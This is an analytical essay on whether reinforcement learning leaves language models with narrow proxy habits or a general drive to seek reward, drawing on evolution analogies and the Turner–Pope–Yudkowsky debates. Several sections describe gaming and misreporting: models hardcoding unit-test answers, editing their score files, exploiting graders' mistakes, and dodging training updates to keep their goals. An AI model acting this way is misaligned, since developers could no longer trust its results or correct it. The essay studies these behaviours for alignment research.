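# Specific proxy drives versus a general drive toward reward in reinforcement-learned models

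## What reinforcement learning does to a language model, and the two predictions

In reinforcement learning, a program does something, a grader gives the result a score called the reward, and the training process adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. AI companies use it extensively to train their language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants), and researchers disagree about what the models learn from it. A model may learn a collection of narrow habits that happened to earn reward, much as evolution left humans with a taste for sugar. Or it may learn one broad habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The two kinds of model can behave identically during training but differently when the grader changes.

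### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. Nobody scores the network's own writing during pretraining. By the end, the model can write code in many styles, with long comments, short ones or none. Its training text also covers programmers, software tests and AI training.

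Reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model itself writes. In the loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model generates responses to a batch of prompts, a grader scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to change the weights a little. The changed model then generates the next batch of responses.

The grader is commonly either a reward model or an automatic check. A reward model is a network trained to score outputs in place of human raters. People compare pairs of responses, and the network learns to give the preferred one the higher score. An automatic check for mathematics can compare the final answer with the known one. For code, it can run unit tests, which call the new code and check what it returns. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes coding tasks for which internal models wrote candidate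 tests; the developers kept the tests that won a majority vote and rewarded the model for code that passed. Automatic checks can be strict. On the repository tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a solution that adds everything requested but fails one of 100 tests of existing behavior earns zero. Many models are trained with both kinds of grader. Reasoning models get a large amount of training on checkable answers and, as Lambert notes, still a large amount on human preferences.

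Neither kind of reward measures exactly what developers want. Unit tests cover only some of the ways code can fail, and a reward model inherits the quirks of the comparisons it learned from. One familiar quirk is a bias toward longer responses. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), these are overrepresented among the responses raters chose, so reward models can learn to use length as a proxy for quality.

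Suppose a coding model's reward is the sum of two scores, a setup that *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses to reason about motives. A solution earns 1 point if it passes its unit tests, and a reward model adds between 0 and 1 for general quality. For equally good code, the reward model happens to give 0.6 if the comments are long and 0.4 if they are short. After training, the developers switch to a new grader that favors short comments, and they tell the coding model about this preference.

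The numbers are invented but the situation is ordinary. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, put the comment "correct code" at the top of programs and asked language models to judge them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on correct Python programs rose from 64.2% to 82.8%, and on incorrect ones it fell from 80.7% to 65.3%. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed only how the prompt presented two candidate solutions, and found that cues of verbosity, among others, shifted the verdicts of two small judge models by large margins. (Those were general language models acting as judges, not purpose-built reward models.)

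The switch from long to short is realistic too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models incorrect answers to school mathematics problems and correct ones, some concise and some padded to well over twice the length. All five showed a length bias. An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward length, penalized padding, sometimes so heavily that they scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. A team that replaced the older model with a newer one could reverse the reward for length without meaning to.

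### The update rule

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods; Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, call them the predominant approach. The basic rule, in the form that *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) gives for a response treated as a single action, is

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an output sampled from the model, π(y | x) is the probability the model gave that output, R is the reward, and J is the expected reward. E is the average over prompts and sampled outputs. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that output more likely, and R scales the size of the move.

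Expected reward on a prompt is the sum, over all possible outputs, of π times R. Changing the weights changes π but not R, so the gradient is the sum of R times ∇π. Since ∇π equals π times ∇ log π, the gradient is the average of R times ∇ log π over the model's own outputs, which we can estimate by sampling.

For the coding model, let p be the probability of long comments, suppose all the code passes its tests, and let a single weight set the log-odds of p. The rule then reduces to p(1 − p) × (1.6 − 1.4). At p = 0.3 this is 0.042, which is positive, so long comments become more common. The model's reason for writing a long comment does not appear in the expression. At p = 0.001 the value is only about 0.0002, because the model almost never writes the long comments that would earn the extra reward. For a simplified class of models, Shang and colleagues prove more generally that mistaken rewards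 for outputs the starting model rarely produces hardly affect the course of training. Pretraining therefore still influences the result. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models finish training without ever having tried some of the tricks that would have earned reward.

In practice, developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so that an output becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. One common method samples several solutions to the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every solution gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. But suppose four solutions all pass their tests, and the two with long comments get a reward of 1.6 while the two with short comments get 1.4. The standardized rewards are +1 for the long ones and −1 for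 the short ones, and they would be the same if the original rewards had been 1.51 and 1.49. So once a model reliably solves a task, a slight bias in the reward model can be all that it still learns from that task.

The model normally never receives the reward itself, although one could build a system that takes it as an input. *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, an essay from December 2022, stresses the order of events: the model acts, the training code scores the finished episodes, and gradient descent alters the weights. The next episode begins with a slightly different model that has no record of the score. The essay therefore treats reward as a way of selecting among possible models, since comparing the model to a dog working for biscuits is misleading. A model can still learn about graders from pretraining text, from a prompt that mentions tests, or from test files in its working directory.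 The two predictions differ on whether such knowledge comes to steer its behavior.

### The two predictions and the intended outcome

Both predictions are about a model's motives. *The behavioral selection model* defines a motive for X as whatever in the model favors actions that the model believes will lead to X. The term helps predict behavior without assuming that the model has feelings or that its network contains a distinct "motive" part.

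The **specific proxy drives** prediction is that training leaves the model with tendencies toward particular features that were correlated with reward, and that each tendency persists when its feature stops earning reward. The coding model would have a habit of writing long comments, another of handling the inputs that unit tests tend to try, and many others. Together they form a patchwork of motives, or a "kludge", that produces high-reward behavior on the training tasks even though none of the motives is aimed at reward itself.

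If training produces a **general drive toward reward**, the model learns to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, across tasks and graders. The coding model would then write long comments because it believes its grader favors them. Such a model is called a reward-seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. This includes a model that pursues approval only as a means, say to avoid modification, as well as one that pursues it for its own sake. Collecting a lot of reward isn't enough to qualify. For example, a model might learn specification gaming, which means finding an unintended output that scores well, such as code with the answers to the unit tests typed in. It might do this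 purely out of habit, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* excludes such rote tricks from the category.

Developers want a third outcome, in which the model does what they want and so writes long comments when, and only when, they want them.

Suppose the developers do want long comments during training, because their customers are beginners. All three models now write working code with long comments, and all three score 1.6. The grader can't tell them apart, because it scores only what they wrote. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that behavior alone cannot distinguish reward-seekers from models that follow their developers' intent, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. They add that a wider range of training tasks may not help, because a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates each grader keeps scoring well.

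The reward rarely matches what the developers want exactly. If the reward model favors more commentary than they would like, a model that behaves as intended earns slightly less reward on every task, and training pushes against it. This makes the intended outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training stops well before reward is maximized. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) argues that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

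### Three tests

The two predictions can be told apart only in situations where they imply different behavior, and three such situations recur in the evidence. In the *new-grader test*, the model faces a grader with different preferences and knows what they are. In the *stale-proxy test*, a feature that used to earn reward, such as code comments, no longer does. The new grader might strip out comments before scoring and deduct a little for each line written. In the *free-reward test*, the model can get the reward without doing the task. For example, it might find that it can edit the file that stores its score. This would be reward tampering, which means changing the reward mechanism itself.

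| | Specific proxy drives | General drive toward reward | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grader favors short comments | Comments stay long until further training wears the habit down | Comments shorten at once, without retraining | Comment length follows the developers' wishes |
| Comments earn nothing and cost a little | Long comments persist | Long comments stop once the model knows | Long comments persist only if the developers still want them |
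| The model can edit its own score | No pull toward the file; the model writes the code | The model edits the file and may skip the code | The model leaves the file alone and writes the code |

If the developers simply switch to a grader that favors short comments and announce the change, shorter comments from the model would be evidence against specific proxy drives but would not show that it seeks reward. A model that cares only about its developers' wishes could reasonably conclude that they chose the new grader because they now want short comments. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call belief transfer, and dealt with it by making the grader's preference conflict with someone else's. For the coding model, this would mean telling one copy that the grader favors short comments while the developers still want long ones, and telling a second copy the reverse. A model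 with the old habit would write long comments both times. A reward-seeker would write short comments in the first case and long ones in the second, and a model that follows its developers' wishes would do the opposite.

The stale-proxy test depends on whether the model has detected that comments no longer earn reward. A reward-seeking model that hasn't detected this will keep adding them, just as a model with a specific drive to add comments would. Even a reward-seeking model that has detected it has no reason to stop if comments don't reduce its reward. Persistence is good evidence for a specific drive only when the model has detected the change and keeps adding comments even though they reduce its reward.

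The free-reward test is the most demanding. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward, and the test offers a similar choice. A model that takes the offer may still be acting on a narrow habit, if editing score files earned reward in training. A model that declines may be a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer, and Redwood Research expects developers to have trouble making such offers credible. It may also be seeking approval as a means to something else, and decline because it recognizes that accepting would get it retrained.

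A real model need not fall wholly into one column. It might have a general drive too weak to overcome an old habit, so that its comments shrink by a third when the grader changes. It might mostly do what its developers want and use a few proxy habits to make up the reward it would otherwise lose. The mixture might also vary by setting. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that relies on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders on long coding tasks that resemble its training. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, so a model may count as a reward-seeker on programming tasks but not when someone asks it for a recipe.

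## Why evolution produced specific drives, and whether the reason applies to AI training

The best-known argument for specific proxy drives starts from human evolution. Natural selection favors genes that increase inclusive fitness, which is the number of copies that reach later generations through their bearers' own children and the relatives those bearers help. Everyone alive descends from ancestors who did well by that measure, yet hardly anyone tries to maximize it. People want food, sex, friends and the respect of their neighbors. If reinforcement learning is enough like natural selection, a model trained on reward should develop drives toward things that accompanied reward, and no drive toward reward itself.

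Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection favored organisms according to their reproductive success.
2. No organism could perceive that quantity, or learn from feedback within its lifetime which actions increased it.
3. Cues that organisms could perceive, such as sweetness, tracked it.
4. Evolution therefore built drives toward the cues, and the drives persisted when the environment changed.

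### The sweet tooth

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses taste buds as its example. Fifty thousand years ago, they directed people toward sugar and fat, which were scarce and critical. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but the taste buds are the same, and a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if the tongue tracked fitness, lettuce would begin to taste delicious and cheeseburgers bad to someone who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients. Evolution is too slow to have made that correction.

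Artificial sweeteners are a clearer example than ice cream, which contains the calories that sweetness used to signal. Sucralose activates the same receptors as sugar but supplies almost no energy, and diet soda tastes sweet even to people who know this. Knowledge does affect what people buy, and many choose diet soda because it lacks calories. But they do so to enjoy the sweetness and stay slim, not to leave more descendants.

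### Why no general drive toward fitness evolved

The phrase "adaptation-executers" comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. They argued that selection can only spread mechanisms that worked well on average in the past, because it has no access to an individual in a particular situation and so can't tailor behavior to it.

In a later chapter, *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mind made only of general-purpose machinery could not have evolved. One reason is that success means different things in different parts of life. Avoiding sex with close relatives increases fitness, but refusing to help them reduces it, so a learner that generalized the first rule to all dealings with relatives would do badly. Another reason is that a system with no built-in knowledge has to consider every alternative it can define, and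 the number of alternatives explodes.

Their remaining reason matters most for AI. The effects of an action on fitness emerge over generations, so nobody can observe them in time to learn from them. Their example is the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived in 1964 for helping relatives. Selection favors helping when

C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative (both measured in reproduction) and r is the degree of relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman two surviving children and gain him three. Half of three is less than two, so selection disfavors helping. Nothing she can see tells her so. Her relatives won't teach her the rule either, because selection acted on them too. It should have made her brother press for help whenever his gain exceeds half her cost, and their mother whenever his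 gain exceeds her whole cost. Here both would urge her to help. Natural selection can find the rule anyway, because it "counts up" the results of alternative designs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, compares a mind that ran on the rule "maximize your offspring" to a chess program whose only rule is "win", which would not help it choose a move. But a program can learn to choose moves if it gets quick feedback. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and the results of games it played against itself. Each game soon produced a result it could learn from, whereas a hunter-gatherer deciding whether to help a brother never got such feedback.

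Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which holds that superhuman AI built with current methods would pursue goals nobody intended. Its online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* begins with the example of a squirrel storing nuts. A squirrel could in principle do this as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, but only if it understood winter, eating, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain capable of this, so selection produced a compulsion to hoard. Likewise, it was easier for genes to connect sweetness to an existing pleasure system than to build a concept of nutrition and connect that.

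Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to take similar shortcuts, and they suggest that chatbots have already acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter users. But in the same piece they write that current models are learning to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button. The first is a specific proxy drive, while the second is much closer to a general drive toward reward. The book's conclusion doesn't depend on which description is right, because developers want neither drive.

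### The behavioral ecologists' reply

Human behavioral ecologists, who study how people's behavior affects their reproduction in different settings, put more emphasis on how well people adjust to those settings. Symons, who was arguing against them, quotes several. Robin Dunbar proposed in 1988 that a single underlying rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring reared to maturity, could produce the variety of social systems within a species by leading to different behavior in different circumstances. Crook and Crook compared the reproduction of Tibetans who did and did not marry polyandrously (several men sharing a wife) and concluded that polyandry increased fitness under certain conditions. They took the central Darwinian prediction to be that people try, consciously or not, to optimize their reproductive success. Turke suggested that conscious planning evolved to deal with novel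 social conditions and makes this flexibility possible.

If they are right, humans behave much like a reward-seeker whose reward is fitness. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Jonathan Birch reports that the idea that organisms act as if maximizing fitness is still widespread in parts of biology, although it has a poor reputation in population genetics. Birch doubts that theory alone can justify such a universal principle and recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions.

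Symons replies that we can learn almost nothing about the mechanism behind people's behavior by counting their children. Either a general drive toward fitness or a collection of ordinary human motives could have produced the Tibetan results. Developers have the same problem when a model that seeks reward and a model that acts from many habits earn identical scores in training.

Symons also points to cases where the adjustment fails. People in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and they know it, because they can see couples of ordinary means with very large families. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, an anthropologist knew people to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, all for enough tobacco and cannabis to last 12 hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men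 with fewer goods were less likely to find wives. (Symons does pass on a concession from Tooby: people since the invention of farming can't have behaved too maladaptively, since there are so many more of them.)

A fixed drive can also produce flexible behavior. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of opening the fridge to eat a slice of Swiss cheese. The hunger came from evolution, but the essay's author had to work out how to satisfy it. Inventive behavior from a language model would therefore not be evidence against specific proxy drives. A coding model with a drive toward long comments could find ways to write them in a programming language it had never seen in training. Its behavior would be evidence against such a drive only if the model followed the grader when the grader no longer favored long comments.

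### Which premises hold for a language model

Training favors outputs according to their reward, so reward can play the role that reproductive success plays in evolution. Perceptible features of the output correlate with reward, as comment length does for the coding model. The premise that organisms could neither perceive nor learn what selection favored is much harder to apply to AI training.

Evolution produced specific drives partly because squirrels and humans acquired drives before they had any concept of what selection favored. A language model, by contrast, has already read about graders before reinforcement learning does much to shape its motives. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, could give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness, a concept that took humanity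 thousands of years to develop. The essay adds that a model can have a concept without that concept being connected to its motives. For example, a model could memorize its developer's statement of values word for word and still play a villain. Alex Turner, who argued in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents pursue, has since changed his view of how much pretrained knowledge of reward matters.

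Feedback also comes far faster in AI training than it did in human evolution. A hunter-gatherer's life produced one count of descendants, and most of what it meant for fitness became clear only after death. A training run can score thousands of attempts at one kind of task. The model never perceives those scores, so in one respect it is as uninformed as the hunter-gatherer. The training process acts on the scores, as natural selection acted on the number of descendants.

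Reinforcement learning has a different range of dispositions to favor than evolution did. Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so a person disposed to do whatever seemed likely to increase it would have had no useful beliefs to act on, and selection would not have favored the disposition. A language model disposed to do whatever it believes its grader rewards may have accurate beliefs about this from the start of reinforcement learning. If acting on those beliefs earns more reward than the model's other habits do, the training update strengthens whatever in the network produced that behavior.

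A model's beliefs about its grader can be accurate because tasks often reveal how they are graded. A prompt that asks for a failing test suite to pass strongly suggests that the tests are the grader, and a mathematics problem with one numerical answer suggests that the grader checks the final answer. Cosmides and Tooby's other two objections to general machinery are also weaker here. Success means different things on a coding task and in a conversation about grief, but a model can work out from the prompt which standard applies. A pretrained model can also use its enormous amount of specific knowledge to narrow down its options, whereas their argument was about systems with none.

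The objection about invisible effects still applies to some parts of the reward. The coding model can infer that its solutions must pass unit tests, but nothing in the task indicates that the reward model scores code with long comments higher. In this respect, the coding model is like the woman deciding whether to help her brother. The pattern appears only across many scored outputs, so the model can't see it, but training can exploit it even if it is slight. The most likely result is a habit of writing long comments. Training might instead teach the model that graders like long comments, a belief that a reward-seeker would drop once someone told it otherwise, but nothing requires such an indirect solution.

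So one model could acquire both kinds of motive from the same training run. It might try to pass tests because it expects to be tested, and write long comments because training has always rewarded them.

### Pope's objection

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that comparing evolution to AI training is a basic mistake. He instead compares the human genome to an AI's training code, since each sets up a learning process, and the connections in a person's brain to the AI's weights, since each stores what that process has learned. Evolution acts on the genome, so it can shape the brain's reward circuitry but has little direct influence on what a person then learns to value, and each generation has to learn from scratch. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's weights, by contrast acts directly on the stored values and behavior.

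In Pope's account of why people like ice cream, ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt had more children, so selection favored reward circuits that respond to those foods. When a modern person tries ice cream, the circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to eat it again. The person learned this taste from the reward of eating ice cream, so it isn't an older learned taste that failed to adapt. Pope therefore describes the ancestral hunter and the modern ice cream eater as two separate training runs of the same system on different data, rather than as a trained system facing a new environment.

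If Pope is right, the sweet tooth is much weaker evidence about proxies than it looks. Diet soda lacks the calories that made sweetness useful to our ancestors, but it still triggers the brain's reward circuits, so the grader that shapes a person's tastes within a lifetime hasn't changed. A closer parallel to the stale-proxy test would be someone who lost their sense of taste but kept ordering dessert. Pope also argues that people who now understand inclusive fitness don't pursue it because selection shaped their reward circuits when nobody had the concept, so it could never favor circuits that attached motivation to that concept. Human history therefore doesn't show what happens when a learner understands the selection criterion while its motives are forming.

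One reader, commenting beneath Pope's essay, accepted the mechanism but argued that Yudkowsky's main point still held. In the ancestral environment, circuits for finding good food and circuits for finding foods like ice cream would have led to the same meals, so selection could not favor one over the other. Training data can leave the same ambiguity. The reader also proposed a different analogy, comparing rounds of training to generations and a model reading its prompt to an organism living its life. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to Pope's broader claim that evolution can tell us nothing about AI. He argues that understanding how one development came about is a poor reason to stop citing evolution altogether, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases.

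The ambiguity argument is sound, but it supports narrow drives no more than a general one, because "write long comments" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same outputs on the training tasks. Our ancestors could not observe fitness, which ruled out a general drive toward it. For a language model, something else has to determine which kind of drive develops.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection had to fit everything it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text. They think this made natural selection favor simple solutions much more strongly. For instance, it could not encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so it sometimes produced people who care about honesty. A language model has room for many habits that each earn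 a little reward on one kind of task, which favors a mix of separate motives. But it also has room for a detailed understanding of graders, and Pope sees no particular reason to expect evolution to favor simplicity more than gradient descent does.

### A fixed target and a moving one

Another argument against the comparison is that evolution never had a steady objective. When factory soot darkened English cities during the Industrial Revolution, dark peppered moths, which had been rare, survived better there than light ones. When the air became cleaner, light moths recovered. Both changes count as selection for fitness, but they favored opposite colors. Developers can keep rewarding the same thing for a whole training run, so on this argument, a model is more likely than an animal to end up pursuing what it was selected for.

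The sweet tooth fits this argument poorly, because it developed while the criterion was stable. Sugar was worth eating for a very long time, so a drive toward sweetness was enough. A constant training objective can have the same effect. If the reward model scores long comments higher throughout training, a habit of writing them earns as much reward as a general drive would, so there is no training pressure to replace it. This is less true when tasks and graders vary. A constant objective may therefore make a model reliably do what earned reward without making it care about reward as such.

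Dog breeding is an intermediate case, and *Selective breeding* proposes it as a better comparison for AI training because breeders, like developers, choose the environment and decide what to favor. Dogs came to respond warmly to human faces and, in many breeds, to attack people very rarely. The essay predicts that models, like dogs, will learn behaviors suited to the situations they trained in rather than an abstract goal of getting reward anywhere. But dogs never understood what their breeders were selecting for, so the comparison doesn't show what a language model would do with that understanding.

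### When training would still produce narrow proxies

The prediction of narrow proxies depends on the learner being unable to tell what the selection process favors. Evolution produced narrow drives instead of a general one because organisms couldn't perceive fitness, and stable cues determined which narrow drives it produced. A modern language model can identify some features of the reward, such as a unit test that the prompt mentions, but not others, such as a reward model's undisclosed preferences about comments. Specific proxy drives are therefore most likely where the reward depends on quirks that the model can't infer from the task. Developers often can't see these quirks either. Pope's remedy for unwanted preferences is not to reward them, which Pope acknowledges is hard when the reward function is a trained network whose exact behavior its creators don't know.

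The premise also holds for a learner without the relevant concepts. A small network that learns a video game from scratch, with no pretraining on text, has no concept of a grader, just as a squirrel has no concept of inclusive fitness. Language models have steadily gained such concepts, so the premise fits them less well.

Even a model that understands its grader well may acquire specific habits before a general drive toward reward. The policy-gradient rule hardly strengthens behavior that a model rarely produces, so a coding model that often writes long comments but seldom acts on its beliefs about the grader will develop the comment habit first. If such habits soon earn nearly all the available reward, a general drive would add little, and training may end before one develops.

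Those habits would be less durable than the taste for sugar if training continued. Evolution has had only a few hundred generations since the invention of farming to adjust human appetites, whereas a developer can weaken a habit in one further training run by changing the grader. Without further training, the weights stay the same, and a deployed model could keep writing long comments for as long as the company offers it.

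## Whether reward can become a trained model's goal

A language model can know a good deal about its grader before reinforcement learning begins, but this doesn't settle whether it could come to pursue reward. Alex Turner made the best-known case against expecting this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He has since withdrawn one of his arguments but stands by his conclusions, which are narrower than the title suggests. People sometimes cite the essay against findings that are consistent with it.

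Turner's test for a reward optimizer is a choice between getting the brain's reward signal without the pizza and getting the pizza without the signal. A reward optimizer reliably takes the signal. Because the test considers only choices, an agent can qualify even if it has no explicit representation of reward. People are hard to classify by this test. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most would take the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they badly needed the calories, but he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

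### Three claims about reward

The essay contains three claims about systems trained by reinforcement learning:

1. Reward is not their goal by definition.
2. Reward functions do not represent goals.
3. These systems will not primarily pursue the reward signal.

The view that reward must be the goal has some authority behind it. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal. Turner also recalls challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, over a talk that presented trained agents as reward maximizers. And there are theorems showing that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimate V(s) of how good each situation s is and repeatedly updates it:

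V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here a is an action, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Each round of updates carries the value of a large reward back one more step. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 100 on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹ × 100, or about 39, at the start. An agent choosing between that and an immediate reward of 10 will take the longer route.

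Turner points out that if human learning worked this way, an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would compel everyone to travel there and take it. Human learning doesn't work this way because people never try most of the actions open to them. The theorems assume that the algorithm accounts for every action, but a model trained with policy gradients learns only from the actions it takes.

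Turner argues that reward functions do not represent goals. A goal ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas he regards reward as a reinforcement schedule, which determines how the network changes. The standardized rewards described earlier fit this view, because a large preference for long comments and a tiny one can produce the same update. Some researchers who had written in 2019 about the gap between a training objective and a model's own objective replied that the dispute was mostly about words. In their view, developers can call reward the objective of training as long as they don't assume that the trained model shares it. The two predictions do not depend on which side is right.

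Whether reward can become a trained model's goal is an empirical question. Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is representing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen rules like "if there is trash in view, grab it". If the robot later finds out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its training has never made its decisions depend on the button. He does expect intelligent agents to acquire some desire for reward, but as a secondary and weaker value.

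Turner responds to the argument that training selects for high reward by saying that it selects just as strongly for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain square, and that square is the only red thing in sight, training favors agents that seek reward, agents that seek the square and agents that seek red things.

Ajeya Cotra argues in the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that a powerful model may "play the training game", which means doing whatever scores best, including exploiting its graders' mistakes. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects otherwise, because they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best-scoring policy. She would want to see researchers predict such shortfalls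 correctly many times before relying on one. Her demand is fair when pursuing reward would score higher than the alternatives. But if a habit already earns full reward, as with the red square, gradient descent can leave it in place and still produce a best-scoring policy.

### Whether thoughts about reward must come first

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is unlikely to become a system's main goal, largely because of timing. Reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, so pursuing reward could become the main goal only if thoughts about reward guided the system's actions early in training, before other goals took hold. But a system doesn't know about reward that early. People seem to fit this pattern, since they come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

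Turner anticipated the objection that an early agent might think "putting this away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced. He replied that a robot working in a blue room could instead think "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue". Either thought would precede the reward, and he saw no reason to expect one more than the other.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the premise that a thought must occur before training can strengthen it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, began pretraining with random weights and no grasp of what words mean. Christiano wrote that, if Turner's reasoning is right, it is hard to see how gradient descent ever got the model to think about meanings. Turner replied that training does build new machinery, but that it builds what the behavior needs. A network that learns to leave mazes has to distinguish exits from walls,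 but it doesn't have to represent where the computer stores its score. In November 2022 Turner revised the essay, which now describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

The maze answer works for a single grader with fixed preferences. But if some of the coding model's tasks reward long comments and others reward short ones, and each prompt describes the grader, the model can't score well without representing something about the grader.

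A weaker form of the premise still holds, because the policy-gradient rule hardly strengthens behavior that a model rarely produces. If reasoning about the grader earns extra reward, training strengthens it about 90 times as much when it occurs in one attempt in ten as when it occurs in one in a thousand.

Pretraining can make that difference, so Turner no longer defends the argument from timing for language models. In a follow-up essay of December 2025, he explained that he had been picturing a robot with a reward button and hadn't appreciated that language models are already "literate" when reinforcement learning begins. Their pretraining text discusses reward and AIs that pursue it, so they may have thoughts about pursuing reward from the start, and training can reinforce those thoughts. Turner did warn in the 2022 essay that he had not analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from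 a pretrained language model. The comparison with blue walls fails too, since the pretraining text contains far more about AIs seeking reward than about AIs seeking blue walls.

Withdrawing the argument doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. A model that has thoughts about reward might rarely act on them or gain nothing by doing so.

### Whether a model would protect the goals it has

Turner also argued that an agent aware of reward may avoid rewards that would change its goal. Suppose an agent has earned 1 point for each raspberry and has learned to seek raspberries. It now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100 points. If it predicts that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, and so get fewer raspberries in the long run, it will stay out of the maze, for much the same reason that people avoid addictive drugs. Training then can't reinforce seeking blueberries, because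 the agent never eats one.

One reader objected that an agent able to foresee the update would also foresee the reward, and that existing planning programs would go straight for the blueberry. Turner answered that people noticed that vices are habit-forming long before they knew about reward circuitry. So such foresight is possible, but a model would also need enough control over its behavior in training to act on it.

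Christiano's objection is more damaging. An agent can avoid temptation only if the situations in which reward differs from its goal are rare and recognizable. In practice, he argued, reward and task completion differ slightly almost everywhere. The coding model earns 0.2 more for long comments on every task, so it can't avoid the temptation the way an agent can by staying out of the maze.

A model can also pursue reward to protect another goal. If training discards whole policies that score badly and copies those that score well, an agent that wants raspberries should eat a blueberry when doing so is rewarded, so that a policy that wants raspberries survives. That agent pursues reward without valuing it for its own sake. But if each update strengthens the particular desire that led to the reward, the agent should leave the blueberry alone. Readers of the essay described both cases, and which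 is closer to the truth depends on the training method and on what the model believes about it.

### Reward optimization and specification gaming

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He nearly agreed and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed. He then decided that the phrase "reward hacking" had misled him. An influential 2016 paper on AI safety had used the phrase for two kinds of behavior, which his follow-up separates.

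Reward optimization means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. An AI might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for whatever input its particular reward model scores highest. Typing in the expected answers to unit tests is instead specification gaming. Turner thinks the cheating seen up to 2025 was almost purely specification gaming, even in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he found cut more corners than any other deployed model he had used. As evidence that models aren't motivated to tamper with reward, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model very rarely rewrote its own reward function.

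The boundary between specification gaming and reward tampering isn't always clear. One reader brought up an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it showed zero seconds. Another suggested asking where the interference occurs in the causal chain from the AI's action to the stored reward. This reader treated the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and so counted the trick as specification gaming. By the same reasoning, a coding model that rewrites a test file is gaming the specification, while one that edits the file holding its score is tampering with reward. But both models have interfered with their own grading, and a developer would have reason to worry about either.

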